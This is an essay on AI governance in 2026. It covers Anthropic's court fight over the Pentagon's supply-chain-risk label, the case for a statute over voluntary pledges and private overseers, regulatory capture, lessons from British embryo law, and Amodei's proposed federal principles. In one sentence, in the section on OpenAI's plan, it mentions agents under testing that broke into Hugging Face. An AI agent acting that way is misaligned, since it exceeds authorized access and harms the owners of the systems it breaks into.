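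Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The courts have so far reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found one designation unlawful and wrote that officials had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront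 enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of that kind.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also warns that others could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

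The Pentagon can reasonably argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Commanders also need to know that their software will work during an operation. But those are reasons to buy from another company. Labelling an American company a security risk because it stated its terms openly is a much more severe step, and other suppliers will have noticed it.

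An outside overseer could not have protected Anthropic here. If an independent board had issued the two limits as a binding decision, that decision would have bound Anthropic but not the Pentagon, which could still have applied the same label. A statute banning fully autonomous weapons would have worked better because such weapons would no longer have been a lawful use. Hegseth's new wording would then not have covered them, and no supplier would have had to refuse alone.

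### What a statute adds

The most basic argument for a statute is that it has democratic authority. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, and that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. Nobody elected METR or the pope to make that decision either, so even a wise and independent overseer can lack a good answer to the question of who gave it the right.

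OpenAI's detailed plan is more cautious than its principle, since the federal office that tested new models could not block them. Companies would report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", which might exclude the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still training and testing them. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the plan for describing this override in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessors that everything else depends on. If Congress passed the override before funding the assessors, companies could face fewer legal requirements for some years than they do now.

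Legislatures also answer only to their own voters. Voters in California and New York have some control over the laws that bind American AI companies, but people in Kenya or Bangladesh, who will live with the same models, have none. A private board with members from many countries may represent them better than any American legislature.

The argument that a law treats rivals equally is easier to defend. Amodei writes in his November essay that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models. Amodei suggests that a law might require 60 to 90 days, at least for models that are significantly more capable. His willingness to wait four to six times as long if rivals must wait too suggests how much competition matters.

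A company also cannot opt out of a statute as it can drop a pledge, let an auditor's contract expire or stop funding a board. To escape the AI Act, it would have to give up selling in Europe. Moving its work abroad is possible in theory, but it would be slow for a company with thousands of staff and tens of billions of dollars in data centres, and the law would still apply to sales to customers in the country it left. Still, no statute covers every competitor, which is presumably why Demis Hassabis has backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

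### Delay, capture and political control

Legislatures are slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Amodei complained in June that legislation "moves very slowly" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He called for a slower pace of AI development in September, and eleven weeks later there were still no new laws (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

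Even the legislators behind the three state laws think governments are too slow. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues asked the companies in September to negotiate a shared limit on their own pace that third parties could verify. They wrote that AI's advances would probably outrun "the current speed of government action", but insisted that such a pact would not replace law. They had just persuaded three legislatures to act, so they had no obvious reason to understate what legislatures can do.

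Regulators can also fall under the influence of companies, because the companies employ most of the people who understand the technology. The field is so small that people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the guide to carrying out California's law, now work for both AI companies and the state. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Anthropic trustee who helped write it, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is at OpenAI. Another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are not improper, and the state office badly needs such people. But an official who may one day want a job at a company has a reason to go easy on it, just as an evaluator does.

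Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor who wants an accounting-style standards board, claims that the EU's AI Act copied the system companies had already built "almost intact". That is too strong, because the act added fines of up to 3 per cent of revenue, which companies had not imposed on themselves. If he is even partly right, the copying could mean either that legislators borrowed from the people who knew most or that the industry wrote its own rules.

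Political control is currently the most serious danger in the United States. Gadinis lists several proposals for a federal overseer. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet department, and Senator John Thune favours an office that could block releases. The president could dismiss the head of any of these bodies. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

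The Pentagon dispute illustrates this danger. A government with the power to license every frontier model could withhold a licence until the company dropped its objection to mass surveillance, and might never have to give that as the reason. Private overseers are a partial safeguard, because they can publish what they found about the model and let people compare it with the official explanation. A better safeguard is to write the statute so that it requires written reasons, sets a deadline and gives the company a quick appeal to a court. None of these would prevent a regulator from blocking a dangerous model.

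### Can law decide moral questions?

Britain has been deciding one set of moral questions by law for more than 30 years. Some people accept law for safety testing but would still leave moral questions to conscience, or to advisers of the kind Anthropic has been consulting.

After the first birth through in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what people should be allowed to do with human embryos. Its members disagreed deeply about what an embryo is, but they recommended a limit on research. Parliament adopted that limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which makes it a crime to keep an embryo for research beyond 14 days. The act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses and inspects clinics and laboratories. Its chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people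 from those professions must be a minority of the other members. Clinics' fees supply most of its income, but a clinic cannot choose another regulator or operate without a licence.

The authority has had to make moral judgements that Parliament did not anticipate. In 2001 it agreed that parents could test embryos both for an inherited disease and for a tissue match with a sick older child. The next year it refused a family because the test could not detect their child's illness, which left tissue matching as its only purpose. Many people found this distinction hard to defend, and the authority dropped it in 2004. A campaigner argued in court that the authority had no power to allow tissue matching at all, and lost in the House of Lords in 2005. After scientists developed a way to prevent some inherited diseases by using part of another woman's egg, Parliament voted in 2015 to allow it and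 left the authority to approve each case.

Regulating embryo research by law did not produce moral agreement, and people who believe an embryo is a person still think the research is wrong. But their representatives voted on it, and they can read the authority's reasons and go to court. That gives them more recourse than a theologian has at a private dinner in San Francisco. Law can therefore handle at least some moral questions.

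Applying the British model to AI would be harder. The 14-day limit is easy to check, but nobody has found an equally clear and important line for AI models. The limit also barely restricted scientists for its first 25 years, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. An equally strict line in AI would cost companies a great deal of money from the start. Patients can also go abroad for treatments not yet offered in Britain. In 2016 a boy was born after doctors from a New York clinic used the egg technique in Mexico, before Britain had licensed anyone to offer it.

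The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies is a public body with much less power. It advises the European Commission, on request or on its own initiative, and publishes its recommendations. On 16 November 2026 it issued a statement on AI with the Commission's chief scientific advisers. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* summarises the statement. The group and the advisers want low-risk uses of AI to move faster than those that are hard to reverse, and they want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without depending on the companies that make them. The Commission can ignore this advice. The group is in effect an advisory council to a government rather than a company, but unlike OpenAI's council on well-being, it is free to choose its subjects and publish its advice. It shows that governments can organise moral advice well, but the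 British authority is better evidence that they can act on it.

### How a legal threat strengthens a voluntary promise

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave the standard account of how persuasion and punishment can work together. They arranged a regulator's options in a pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom, followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, a criminal penalty, suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up one level each time the company fails to respond, and moves back down when the company cooperates.

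A regulator that starts with punishment antagonizes companies that meant to comply, but one that can only persuade gives other companies no reason to listen. If the regulator can escalate to severe enough penalties, most disputes end before it has to use them, and companies answer a private evaluator's questions promptly because they know the regulator might ask next. Short and Toffel's finding that factories kept their promises better when inspectors watched them closely fits this account.

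Under American AI law, a company may face an evaluator's criticism, bad publicity and a fine of $1 million, but nothing stronger. These are weak deterrents. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, and settling an evaluator's finding would delay it by a month. At the third quarter's rate, waiting would cost about $570 million, more than 500 times the fine. The maximum European fine, based on a year's revenue at the same rate, would be about $2 billion. The company would then expect to lose money by launching early if it thought it had more than about a 28 per cent chance of paying the full amount. A regulator that could suspend the model would not need to set the fine so precisely.

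The Pentagon escalated faster than Ayres and Braithwaite would have advised, going from a meeting to something close to its heaviest sanction in seven days. Anthropic argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Other companies may conclude that talking politely with the government is no safer than open conflict.

Ayres and Braithwaite also worried about capture, since a regulator that bargains with the same few companies year after year may come to share their views. They proposed giving public interest groups access to everything the regulator sees, a part in the negotiations, and the right to take a company to court if the regulator would not. The risk of capture is a good reason to keep outside overseers even under a strict statute, because METR or a consumer group could tell the public when a regulator had ignored a finding.

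### Do voluntary schemes delay law?

The same threat can work against legislation, because a company that fears a law may improve just enough to make legislators lose interest. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this and tested it on toxic emissions in American states. Companies cut their emissions more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater. The economists argue that such self-regulation can leave everyone better off, because the public gets some improvement without a political fight. But the public then relies on companies to maintain the improvement after the threat has faded.

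AI companies made their first promises to the White House in 2023 and more in the Accord of September 2026, and Congress passed no frontier safety law between the two. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, has argued that developers are responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. A voluntary accord gives an official with this view a convenient reason not to pursue a law. But he might well have opposed a law even without the Accord, so the Accord may not have delayed one.

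At the state level, voluntary schemes seem to have helped legislation. The leading companies had been publishing safety frameworks for years, so California's legislators only had to make an existing practice compulsory. The resulting law is modest, but the governor's 2024 veto of a more ambitious bill suggests that such a bill would not have become law even if companies had done nothing and alarmed everyone. A voluntary scheme is less likely to become a substitute for law if it has an end date, after which legislators must decide whether to make it binding.

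### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. Stanton sets them out in more detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or began using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test every frontier model, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
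3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access.
4. A speed limit, perhaps a waiting period, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. The law would also moderate how fast AI advances across the whole industry.

The second and third principles would give legal force to much of the oversight that companies now accept voluntarily. In the earlier example of the unresolved finding, the evaluator would have a legal right to be there, and an official could stop the launch. Amodei proposes giving the government this power even though his company is fighting it in court, and he wants a defined procedure for such orders to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

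The fifth principle is the vaguest and could be the most important. Somebody would have to measure the whole industry's progress and decide what pace was safe. Whoever was ahead when the limit began might stay ahead. Karpf has asked why Amodei should be the one to set the pace.

Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could go further in most areas. OpenAI's plan would prevent them from doing so on frontier safety. He would also keep existing liability law, so that a company could not defend itself in court merely by showing that it had complied with the federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers the safety standard Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate".

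Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen report that he wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," and argued that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building. His economic reasoning is sound, because a risk assessment that costs $2 million is a negligible expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up.

But Amodei's rules are for frontier models, and a start-up that adapts an existing model for an insurance company is not training one. California exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties, and a federal law could do the same. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a bill that counted every adapted version of a frontier model as a new one. Exempting small developers still leaves a risk, because people can download some smaller models and strip out their safeguards.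 A law would have to cover those developers to address that risk, which would do the harm Sacks describes.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, who teaches public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed and overriding a veto with Republican help was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have "seen the consequences of their inaction".
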